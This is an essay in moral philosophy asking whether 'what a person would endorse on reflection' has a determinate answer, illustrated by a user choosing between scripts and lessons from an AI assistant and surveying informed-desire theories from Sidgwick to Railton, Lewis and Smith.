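# What a person would endorse on reflection, and whether the question has a determinate answer

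## What does it mean to endorse something on reflection?

To endorse something on reflection is to approve of it after thinking it over under suitable conditions, with the relevant facts, enough time, and perhaps someone to talk to. Philosophers use the idea to explain what is good for a person, and economists and legal scholars use a similar idea to judge policies that steer people's choices. AI developers use it too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts those forms of reliance on Anthropic's AI model Claude that "a person would endorse on reflection".

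People have seldom done the reflecting, so a claim about what they would endorse on reflection is usually a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if things were different. The "if" part, called the antecedent, describes the imagined reflection. In ordinary use it is very short ("on reflection", "if she thought about it"), and what the person would endorse can depend heavily on how we fill in the details.

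Take an invented case. Every Monday Dana asks an AI assistant for a short script that tidies a spreadsheet. She could learn to write it herself. The assistant could hand over the script, teach her to write it, or hand it over with an explanation of how it works. If Dana had ten minutes to consider the matter and knew the basic facts, she would endorse getting the script. If she thought about it for a year, she would endorse being taught. If she talked to an adviser she trusts, she would endorse getting the script with an explanation. Each of these is something Dana would endorse on reflection, and they are different things for the assistant to do. (To endorse an option here means to approve of it over the alternatives. Bare approval would produce no conflict, since Dana could approve of all three.)

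An idealization is the change one imagines in Dana or her circumstances before consulting her judgment. A specification is a complete statement of an idealization, fixing her information, time, deliberation and advice, and the order in which they come. The actual self is Dana as she is, and the idealized self is Dana as she would be under a given specification. Let E(s) be the option Dana would endorse under specification s. E has one value for the ten minutes, another for the year and a third for the talk with the adviser, so asking what Dana would endorse "on reflection" means asking for a value of E without naming an s. Leaving out s would do no harm if E had the same value for every specification worth considering. Convergence is this agreement across specifications, and Dana's case was constructed to lack it.

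### Present desire, hindsight and benefit

Dana wants the script now, and that is true whatever she would want in other circumstances. The simplest account of a person's good considers only actual wants like this one. As Heathwood describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, what is good for people is getting what they want. The standard objection is that people can want things out of ignorance. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it is water. But people can also have wants they disapprove of even when they are well informed. A smoker may know all about smoking, want a cigarette, and wish they didn't want it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control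 issue, and 70 percent agreed that they did, though most of those agreed only "somewhat". Sunstein calls this quick test preliminary, but it suggests that many people recognise a difference between what they want and what they approve of wanting.

A second example in the same LessWrong essay shows why it matters how we question the idealized self. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Likewise, a Dana who knew everything relevant would know how to write the script, and would want neither the script nor the lessons for herself. It is more useful to ask what she would want for the actual Dana, who does not know how to write it.

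Approval after the event is another attitude, and it is easy to mistake for reflective endorsement because both involve looking at a choice from some distance. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose otherwise, should make people better off as judged by themselves. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, prefers it, and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, the default is an expensive plan with fuller cover, and she prefers that one. Her approval is sincere in both worlds, so the designer of the default cannot use it to choose between the two plans, though it would still rule out a plan that she came to dislike. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing choices, where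 people might be happy with either option once they had taken it.

Later approval can also be worthless as a guide. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a drug that would lead its taker into terrible choices while making them glad to have taken it. Nobody would infer that they should take it. The problem remains even if we set aside gladness that is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. If she has the child, she will love it and will quite reasonably be glad that she did not wait. Harman argues that she should wait all the same. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and she does not yet love this child. So Harman rejects the principle that people should now prefer whatever they expect to prefer later, reasonably and from a position no worse than their present one. "I'll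 be glad I did it" remains good reasoning when the gladness is a sign that the choice was the best one in the ways the person should care about, as when an author expects to be glad of an evening's work.

After a year of lessons, Dana may be proud of her skill, and after a year of ready-made scripts, she may be pleased with the hours she saved. Either way, the assistant's choice will have helped produce her approval. Reflective endorsement is supposed to avoid this by having her compare the options before she lives through any of them. How well it does so depends on how the reflection is specified. If Dana first tries a month of lessons to learn what they are like, that month will produce some of her approval in the same way.

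Finally, something may be good for Dana whatever she would say about it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) describes objective-list theories, on which people are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not these satisfy their preferences. If skill belongs on the list, lessons do Dana some good even if no amount of reflection would lead her to endorse them. A defender of such a list can still care what she would endorse for reasons other than her welfare, such as respect for her right to decide.

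### What a specification has to fix

Philosophers discuss information more than any other variable. In the ten minutes, Dana has basic facts, such as roughly how long the lessons would take, but might not know how often the script will break or what it is like to be able to program. Full information would cover every fact relevant to the choice. Many writers count among those facts what each option would be like to live through, which may be hard to convey to someone who has not lived through it.

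If Dana has a year to think, she may also change jobs or lose interest in spreadsheets in that time. We therefore have to specify whether she lives through the year or only thinks for that long while the rest of her life stays the same.

Deliberating means using the information and the time, for example to imagine each option vividly, to ask where her wish for the script came from, or to check her preferences for consistency. Fumagalli notes that theories of informed preference usually include a consistency condition. The common example is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

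Advice brings in another person's emphasis as well as their knowledge. In Sunstein's example, a patient named Thomas cannot decide whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses how much he has to lose by refusing, but he decides against it if the doctor advises against it and stresses how much he has to lose by going ahead. The condition "after talking to his doctor" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies what the doctor says and how.

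A fifth thing to fix is the order in which a person learns things. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that learning the same things in a different order may lead a person to different values. Suppose Dana's adviser begins by asking what she would like to be able to do in five years. If they talk before her year of thought, she may spend the year on that question, but if they talk afterwards, she may already have an answer to some other question and defend it. Ten facts can be learned in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and although most of the differences between them surely have no effect, some might.

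Dana's three reflections differ in several of these respects at once. The year gives her more time and probably more information, and the adviser supplies facts as well as opinions. So the case does not show which difference affects what she endorses. Finding out would require changing them one at a time.

### Three jobs for the counterfactual

How exact a specification must be depends on its purpose. The most ambitious purpose is to say what makes something good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, summarises one family of such views, on which a person's good is roughly whatever she would want for her own life if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, her circumstances and the courses her life could take. On such a view, lessons are good for Dana because her idealized self would endorse them. If her idealized self endorsed them because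 they were already good for her, reflection would be a way for Dana to discover her good, but something else would make the lessons good for her.

A definition of someone's good has to be very precise, though crazy88's essay probably goes too far in requiring an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. A correct account of what a heap is would leave some piles of sand undecided, because the concept is vague, and what is good for Dana may be vague in the same way. But the vagueness of the definition has to match the vagueness of the thing defined. If "on reflection" can mean after ten minutes or after a year, the definition leaves open whether lessons or ready-made scripts are better for Dana. A defender of the theory can't look elsewhere for the answer, because on this view her good is just what she would endorse.

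A more modest use treats the counterfactual as evidence of what is good for a person. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They allow, as Fumagalli reports, that preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for people who seek their own benefit and judge it well. Idealization can then help by making the person a better judge of her own good. Evidence can be rough and still useful, as a thermometer that reads a degree high is useful to anyone who knows that it does. If ten-minute reflections tend to undervalue benefits that arrive slowly, Dana's ten-minute verdict for the script counts for less. The disagreement among her three verdicts is a reason for lower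 confidence, but it need not mean that there is no fact about what is good for her. This use requires some idea of her good apart from the counterfactual, since otherwise it is unclear what the counterfactual is evidence of.

The remaining job of an account of reflective endorsement is to tell an agent how to act on someone's behalf. crazy88's essay discusses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that acts on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky explains what such a proposal requires by comparing it to a chess program. Defining a winning position in terms a computer can check helps the programmer, whereas describing a good move as wise and well-informed does not. With that definition, the program can search for moves that lead to a winning position, and can approximate the search when the full version would take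 too long.

So an agent needs a procedure precise enough to carry out with the data and time it has. The output may sometimes be wrong, and it may be coarse, since Dana's assistant only has to choose among a few responses. But the procedure must always produce an output, because the assistant will do something on Monday morning, even if that is to ask Dana which option she would like. It therefore needs a rule for the case where the idealized selves disagree. A tie-breaking rule is acceptable in an agent, but it would look arbitrary in a definition of Dana's good, because it would make her good depend on a convention that someone adopted for convenience.

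### An unknown answer and a missing one

A question is determinate if it has one correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it, and there are many determinate questions that nobody can answer. What Dana would endorse after a year of reflection could be one of them, since nobody has watched Dana reflect for a year and people may never be able to predict the result.

To separate the two, we can imagine an observer who knows everything about Dana, including what she would endorse under every specification. The observer knows that she would endorse the script after ten minutes of reflection, lessons after a year, and the script with an explanation after reflecting with the adviser. If the observer still cannot say what Dana would endorse on reflection, the reason is not that a fact about her is missing.

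If there is an answer we don't know, it makes sense to gather more evidence by asking Dana, watching what she does, or consulting people like her, but if there is no answer, more evidence about Dana will only make the table more accurate. The difference also affects what a probability means. When an assistant says there is a 60 percent chance that Dana would endorse lessons, the claim is definite if the assistant has a specification in mind. Without one, it is unclear what would make the estimate right or wrong.

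The question could lack an answer in at least three ways. The simplest is that nobody has stated the conditions for the reflection. "What would Dana endorse if she thought about it?" may be like "How far is it to the station?" from a speaker who has not said which station. Context often supplies the missing detail, and when it does not, the listener can ask.

Even when the conditions for reflection are stated, they can allow more than one outcome. Suppose Dana prefers the plain script to lessons, lessons to an explained script, and an explained script to the plain one, and the conditions require her to remove the inconsistency by giving up one of these preferences. If she gives up the first, lessons come out on top; if the second, the explained script does; if the third, the plain script does. Each choice makes her preferences consistent. Removing errors does not always leave a single answer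 either. Sunstein's Gretchen, who by stipulation has no behavioural bias, eats high-calorie meals in the office cafeteria and likes them, but when her employer moves the salads to the front, she eats salad and likes that.

Trying to fix this by adding detail, such as where the salads stand or which preference Dana gives up, tends to replace one loose specification with several exact ones, and there may be no reason to prefer any of them. An answer can therefore be missing in a third way, when equally reasonable conditions each have a definite outcome but the outcomes differ. This happens in Thomas's case once the specification includes the doctor's emphasis, since neither emphasis is obviously the correct one.

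Dana's case looks like this too, even if the right standard of reflection varies with the choice, because the standard then depends on whether hers counts as a small choice made every week or a large one made once. Fumagalli holds that the amount of information a person needs for a preference to count as informed may justifiably vary with the choice, and perhaps the same goes for time. On any single Monday, ten minutes of reflection seems plenty for a choice about a spreadsheet script, and a year would be absurd. But fifty Mondays add up to a decision about whether Dana becomes someone who can write scripts, and ten minutes looks hasty for a decision of that size. Dana may never have thought of her choice in either way.

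## How have philosophers described the ideal reflector?

The right amount of reflection for Dana may depend on how large her choice is, but the best-known philosophical theories each use one kind of ideal reflector for every choice, from what to drink to how to live. Most of these theories are accounts of what a person's good, or reason to act, consists in, so their exact wording matters.

The theories share a form, which López de Sa states as a schema in *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (2006). On this schema, a thing has a given value if and only if it is disposed to produce a response R in subjects S under conditions C. In a theory of Dana's good, the subject is Dana, and the theory must specify the response (a desire, a choice of plan, a wish about her own desires) and the conditions. López de Sa excludes "whatever-it-takes" conditions, which would make the schema trivially true.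 For example, we would learn nothing about Dana from being told that her good is what she would want under whatever conditions lead her to want what is good for her.

In the theories below, the ideal reflector is a version of the person in question. Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) is instead a single impartial and all-knowing judge whose reactions settle what is morally right for everyone.

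### What an informed person would want

The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). The definition crazy88 quotes says that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to him. Sidgwick's full sentence adds that he must also imagine these consequences adequately. The test depends on what he would desire before the consequences arrive, not on his approval afterwards, which was no help in choosing between Mary's two health plans.

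In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls considers plans of life rather than single actions. For Rawls, a person's good is the plan they would choose with "deliberative rationality", which means reflecting carefully, in light of all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan. This bears on whether Dana's choice is a small one made every week or a large one made once, because a reflector who compares whole plans would consider all fifty Mondays together.

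A decade later the economist John Harsanyi added a condition on the person's state of mind. He defined a person's rational wants as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Unless we can identify that state of mind independently, the condition comes close to the "whatever it takes" clause that López de Sa rules out.

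Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, although it does not belong to any school of therapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person confronts a desire with relevant information by representing that information to themselves repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake. Few people would doubt that facts can change other desires. He then proposes replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

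Two restrictions make Brandt's reflector more modest than Sidgwick's. The reflector has only the available information, so a desire counts as rational if only an undiscovered fact would remove it. Brandt also excludes influence from a speaker's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. He wants only facts and logic to affect the reflector's desires. Thomas's doctor could therefore tell him the risks of the operation but could not recommend it. It is less clear whether the doctor could dwell on how much Thomas has to lose, since Brandt's procedure includes representing information vividly.

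Brandt accepts that some desires will survive any number of vivid reminders of the facts because the person learned them so firmly in childhood, and he counts these desires as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who still craves drink after losing his family, job and friends would then have a rational desire. He suggests calling a desire rational if facts would create or strengthen it, irrational if they would weaken it, and neither if they would leave it unchanged. This seems an improvement, at least for anyone who wants to use the test as evidence of a person's good, because it separates desires that the facts support from desires that facts don't affect. Brandt's definition also doesn't say how many reminders the person should have, though a desire might survive ten and fade after a hundred.

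crazy88 has a useful pair of terms for the difference between Brandt's approach and Sidgwick's. An idealized agent, in the narrow sense, simply has certain ideal characteristics, such as complete foresight. An extrapolated agent is what the person would become by undergoing certain changes or experiences, and need not be ideal at all. Brandt's reflector is closer to an extrapolated agent. A process raises questions of length and order that a description of a finished state can pass over, though if different routes to the finished state would leave the person wanting different things, the questions return.

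### The filmgoer and the conditional fallacy

Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt all ask what the improved person would want, which causes a difficulty that more information cannot remove. For example, a filmgoer needs to look up the screening times. Suppose we define this as good for her if and only if she would want to do it if she were fully informed. Her fully informed self would already know the times and would not want to look them up, so the definition implies that looking them up is not good for her. Her reflection was faultless, but imagining her fully informed removed the ignorance that made looking them up useful.

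Robert Shope named this mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978, and Robert Johnson raised it in 1999 against theories of reasons for action. The mistake is to analyse a fact using a counterfactual whose antecedent, if it came true, would change that fact. Tubert (2016) explains in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that the problem affects all the reasons people have only because they are not fully rational, including reasons to seek information and to become more rational. A theory based only on what a fully informed Dana would want for herself would therefore count against lessons, however much good they would do.

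The same mistake can lead philosophers to attribute reasons to people who don't have them. Tubert discusses Michael Smith's example, adapted from Gary Watson, of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Tubert calls the approach that fails here the exemplar model, because under it, people should do what a more rational version of themselves would want to do.

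The same problem can arise for dispositions that have nothing to do with value. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers the simple analysis on which a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. In his example, a sorcerer owns a fragile glass and, if anyone strikes it, will cast a spell that makes it tough before it can break. Until then he does nothing, so the glass is physically just like the other fragile glasses from the same production line and is as fragile as they are. Yet it would not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it.

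The lack of a disposition can be finkish too. C. B. Martin, whose refutation of the simple analysis Lewis defends, imagined a dead wire connected to a machine that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The simple analysis wrongly implies that the wire is live before anything touches it. Lewis cites Shope's paper alongside Martin's, and their cases are alike. Testing the filmgoer removes what we wanted to detect, as with the glass, while testing the squash player adds something that was not there, as with the wire.

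Lewis repairs the analysis by appealing to a property of the glass, B. The glass is fragile because, if someone struck it and it kept B, the blow and B together would cause it to break. This can be true even though the glass would in fact lose B if struck. We can still ask what would happen if it kept B, although that situation is further from reality than one in which someone merely strikes it.

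The same repair does not work directly for the filmgoer, because she cannot be both fully informed and ignorant of the screening times. We could give her every fact except the times, but then we need a rule for which facts to withhold. In an example from Bernard Williams, which Tubert also discusses, a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds gin, but it holds petrol. The rule would have to let him learn what is in the glass while keeping the times from the filmgoer. It is hard to see how a rule could do this without relying on a prior judgment about what is good for each of them.

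### Railton's adviser

A different solution is to give the information to one version of the person and leave the action to another. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about A's own body, mind, circumstances and history and about the relevant laws of nature. The resulting person, A+, also makes no mistakes about how to achieve given ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

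Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves milk, partly because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel, and milk would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if he didn't drink them, so he might want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both acted on their desires, but Railton says Tad felt better because his desires better matched his interests.

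The filmgoer's fully informed self can now want her to look up the times. The squash player's rational self, knowing what the actual player would do if she walked over to her opponent, can want her to leave the court and calm down. A fully informed Dana, or Dana-Plus, can want the actual Dana to have lessons. Railton says he puts the question this way because of the need for information. A+ wants no more information, because there is none left to get, but would want more if put in the place of the less informed A. Later writers call this the advice model, or the advisor model.

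Railton uses what Lonnie-Plus would want to identify what is good for Lonnie, but he thinks that facts about Lonnie and his surroundings, rather than this counterfactual, make it good. The facts that give Lonnie an interest in clear liquids include his dehydration, his tastes, his capacity to acquire new ones, and the effects of various drinks. These facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Railton compares this to the case of a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and is therefore 20 percent confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The objective probability explains the physicist's confidence, not the other way around.

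This resembles Lewis's treatment of the glass, which is fragile because of a property it has now, whatever would happen to that property in a test. It gives Railton some protection against the conditional fallacy, but he still has to describe A+ precisely. Lonnie has indefinitely many physical and psychological features, and his interest consists of the ones Lonnie-Plus would rely on in forming a view. If two equally good versions of Lonnie-Plus relied on different features, we would have two candidates for Lonnie's interest.

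Railton raises both worries in footnotes. He admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being in A's place, and that giving people so much information may change the interests we want to observe. Even asking people about their ordinary preferences tends to affect the answers. Railton concludes that attributing interests requires caution and a "perturbation theory", an account of how the measurement disturbs the thing measured, but he does not supply one.

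Railton is also unsure whether the description of A+ is definite enough. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, Railton accepts that several alternatives are equally good for A. The more serious worry is that there is no definite fact about what A+ would want, and he suggests two replies. The first is that we often know how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him, and a large change could be a series of small ones. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls a big "if". The second is that people who share more beliefs tend to share more desires, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs might largely fix A+'s desires. He calls that another big "if", because it assumes that his description does fix all of A+'s beliefs.

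### Lewis on valuing and Smith on rationality

David Lewis's dispositional theory of value uses a different response and different conditions. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He identifies valuing, a favourable attitude, with desiring to desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't therefore desires smoking without valuing it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. A chemist's complete description of smoking would not be enough for someone who could not imagine what it is like.

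Lewis called his general position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). On this view, roughly, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes, so it matters whose attitudes count, and when. López de Sa, who favours an account like Lewis's, uses the television comedy *The Simpsons* to separate two readings. Suppose our sense of humour changed completely and the programme no longer amused anyone. It would still be funny if being funny means amusing us as we actually are, but not if it means amusing us however we happen to be. López de Sa thinks the second answer is the natural one. The same choice arises for a theory of Dana's good if a year of reflection would change what she is disposed to care about. Railton's theory refers to facts about a person at a particular time, so it allows for lessons that are not good for Dana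 now but would be good for her next year.

One objection to Lewis is that people can always wonder whether what they are disposed to value is really valuable. Lewis answers that when we investigate values we ignore the possibility that the two differ, and that his theory explains why, since it rules that possibility out. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that we do ignore it, and mentions someone who cares about having very clean and tidy surroundings but is not convinced that this has great value. Lewis could reply that such a person may not desire to have this desire, or would lose the second-order desire after imagining the alternatives fully, though this reply depends heavily on the ideal conditions. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not shown that his theory captures what people already mean by value, but she allows that it might be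 a good proposal for what to mean by it.

She also suggests that people may scrutinise what they care about for the sake of the exercise itself, more than to learn a fact about their own dispositions. They would then not want an oracle to tell them the result, just as readers of a thriller don't want to learn who the murderer is on the first page. If she is right, a correct report of what Dana would value might not give Dana everything she wants from reflection.

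Michael Smith includes more in the idea of rationality. In his opening paper for *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston in which Lewis's paper first appeared, Smith says that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it when deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One uncontroversial principle is that if doing something is desirable, the means to it is desirable to that extent. Smith's example of a principle that might support morality is limited altruism, which says that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is to that extent desirable. If no principles of this kind are valid, Smith accepts that judgments of rightness are strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of what rightness is.

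In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith treats the improved self as an adviser. On his account, a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith also expects fully rational people to agree with one another, and the usefulness of his definition partly depends on this further claim. Railton's A+, by contrast, reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants, but someone who cares nothing for other people could become A+ and still not care. If Smith's principles are valid, rationality would require that person to start caring.

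### What the definitions fix, and what they mean for Dana

Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton define a person's good, while Brandt defines rational desire, Lewis defines value, and Smith defines rightness or reasons. All of their theories have to describe a reflector, and the table compares those descriptions. "No condition" means that the definition doesn't set one.

| Theory | Information | Time | Deliberation | Advice |
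|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | All consequences of every open course of action, accurately foreseen | The desire is a present one; no length of reflection | Adequate imagining of the consequences | No condition |
| Rawls | All relevant facts, including what each plan would be like to carry out | No condition | Careful reflection on whole plans | No condition |
| Brandt | Available information relevant to the desire | Repeated exposure at appropriate times; no number of repetitions | Vivid representation of facts, and logic | Excludes prestige and evaluative language |
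| Railton | Full information about the person, their circumstances and the laws of nature | No length of reflection | Unlimited powers of thought and imagination; no errors about means | The idealized self advises; no outside adviser |
| Lewis | The fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing valued | No condition | Imagining | No condition |
| Smith | All relevant true beliefs and no false ones | No condition | Correct deliberation by principles of reason | The idealized self advises; no outside adviser |

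Nearly all the detail in these definitions concerns information, and none specifies whether Dana should have ten minutes or a year to reflect. Perhaps these philosophers assumed that a reflector with unlimited powers would finish immediately, or that extra time makes no difference once the reflector has all the facts. The second assumption is about human psychology and could be false.

Brandt's theory and Railton's can lead to different results for Dana. Suppose she has disliked programming since school, for itself and not because of anything she believes about it. To apply Brandt's test, she goes over the available facts repeatedly and vividly, such as how long the lessons take, how often such scripts break, and how other beginners get on. Her dislike survives, so it counts as rational, and if nothing else changes she will go on preferring the ready-made script. Suppose also that her dislike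 would fade by the third lesson and she would come to enjoy the work. No evidence available today would reveal this, but Dana-Plus knows it. Lonnie-Plus took account of Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes, and if Dana-Plus does the same, she may well want the actual Dana to take the lessons.

Brandt's and Railton's theories might still have different implications for Dana even if Brandt's version of her knew that her dislike would fade. She could know this and still have the dislike, just as people who know they would get used to cold water still dislike getting in. Brandt asks whether Dana would still have the dislike if she knew the facts, while Railton asks whether a better-informed Dana would want the actual Dana to act on it.

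Both theories give little role to the adviser Dana trusts, whose influence led her to endorse the script with an explanation. Brandt would let the adviser supply facts but would exclude the effect of Dana's trust if it works like prestige. Dana-Plus already knows anything an adviser could tell her. Someone who thinks good advice does more than supply facts needs a different idealization.

### What the adviser wants for the person

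The advice model handles the filmgoer's case, but it needs a rule for how much of the actual person's psychology the adviser should take as given. She has to accept that the squash player is too angry to shake hands safely, but she should not accept the other man's wish to drink from a glass of petrol. Tubert draws the line between motivated and unmotivated desires. A motivated desire rests on another desire through some reasoning, as a wish to catch the number 5 bus may rest on a wish to go to the beach and a belief that the bus goes there. If the belief is false, the wish to catch the bus loses its support. An unmotivated desire, such as a sudden longing for the beach, rests on no other desire, so it can't be criticized in this way.

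Tubert holds that a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances if and only if the version of her that deliberates soundly would advise her to do it. Her circumstances include what she is able to do and her unmotivated desires, which are those that rest on no other desire. Dana's wish for the script probably rests on a wish for a tidy spreadsheet and a belief that the script is the quickest way to get one, so her adviser may set it aside. Her dislike of programming is unmotivated, so the adviser has to work around it. Brandt would test the same dislike against the facts and call it irrational if it disappeared. An account of the ideal reflector must therefore also specify which desires to hold fixed, and that choice can affect the advice.

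Tubert uses these limits to defend the model against Johnson and David Sobel, who object that it breaks the connection between a person's reasons and what could motivate her, because the adviser's wants belong to someone else. But an adviser who takes account of what the person can do and already cares about will not recommend something wholly out of her reach. Advice fitted so closely to her weaknesses may, however, overlook some of her reasons. Philip Pettit and Smith conclude that the squash player has "no reason at all" to shake her opponent's hand, which seems right as advice for the next five minutes but less plausible as a full account of her situation. She would presumably be better off if she were able to shake hands, and may have reason to become someone who can.

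Another gap is that full information and good reasoning about means do not guarantee that an idealized adviser wishes her actual self well. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines that John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's desire serves his own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. An idealized self's desires for her actual self might be similar. If she wants leisure for herself and hard work for her less informed counterpart, we should not infer that hard work is good for the counterpart, because she may just have a perverse wish to see her counterpart suffer.

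The obvious remedy is to require the adviser to be benevolent. Shemmer points out that this makes the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at their well-being, which is the thing being defined. Another remedy is to have the adviser start from what she wants for herself and remove whatever the actual person would not enjoy. For example, an adviser with a trained palate would want fine wine for herself but not for someone who could not taste the difference. Shemmer objects that this also relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being.

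Railton's exact wording gives him a partial answer. A+ considers what he would want if he were in A's place, whereas John forms wishes about his neighbour from the outside. Ordinary concern for himself could therefore substitute for benevolence. But A+ still brings his own outlook to A's situation. Shemmer imagines an idealized self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. This idealized self now thinks it desirable for the actual person to convert as well, and would presumably think so even when imagining himself in that person's place. Yet converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view.

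Shemmer therefore proposes two constraints that do not mention well-being. The advice must be reasonable, and the actual person must in principle be able to reasonably accept it, meaning that someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. These constraints exclude the convert's advice. Shemmer thinks they yield the only coherent and determinate version of Railton's theory, but that this version no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

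The circularity is mainly a problem for a definition. An agent acting on Dana's behalf can use a rough stipulation of what it is to care about her, but someone has to make that stipulation, and there is more than one way to make it. Two versions of Dana-Plus could both know everything about spreadsheets, lessons and Dana, reason without error, and still disagree. One might care most that the actual Dana becomes more capable, and so want her to take the lessons. The other might care most that she has her afternoons free, and so want her to have the script.

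## Does a counterfactual with unstated conditions have a truth value?

Both versions of Dana-Plus fit Railton's description of a fully informed adviser, just as ten minutes, a year and a talk with an adviser all fit the phrase "on reflection". When a description fits several imagined people who want different things, the sentence "Dana would endorse lessons on reflection" may be neither true nor false. Philosophers of language have well-developed theories of such sentences, because people hardly ever state all the conditions of a counterfactual.

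The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only if we assume that the match is dry, that there is oxygen in the room, and so on, with no obvious end. We can't complete the list by assuming that everything else stays as it actually is, because one of the actual facts is that the match did not light. We could keep only the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, but that explains one counterfactual using others. Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1947. The same problem arises when we imagine Dana reflecting for a year, since someone has to decide whether she keeps her job, her adviser and her interest in spreadsheets throughout.

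### The closest situation

In 1968 Robert Stalnaker proposed that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest possible world where its antecedent holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and closeness is measured from the actual world. David Lewis's 1973 account allows several worlds where the antecedent holds to be equally close, and requires the consequent to hold in all the closest ones. His official condition is that some world where both antecedent and consequent hold is closer than any where the antecedent holds and the consequent doesn't. The two conditions are equivalent unless worlds where the antecedent holds get closer and closer without end, so that none is closest.

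A close situation resembles the actual one in the respects that matter, but it is hard to say which respects those are. Lewis first relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by ranking the respects of similarity. He put avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature first, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding small breaches. He gave approximate resemblance little or no weight.

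For Dana, this means we keep her life as it was up to Monday morning, make a small change that gives her time to think, and let events follow from there. A possible course of reflection doesn't count for more because it leads her to the choice she actually makes. If it did, we would tend to conclude by default that she would endorse her present wish for the script.

Context also helps determine which situations are closest. W. V. Quine compares two sentences about the Korean War: "If Caesar had been in charge, he would have used the atom bomb" and "If Caesar had been in charge, he would have used catapults." People discussing Caesar's brutality keep his character but give him modern weapons, so the first sentence sounds right to them. The second sounds right to people discussing his choice of weaponry, because they keep his ancient equipment. Neither group is mistaken, because they hold different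 facts about Caesar fixed.

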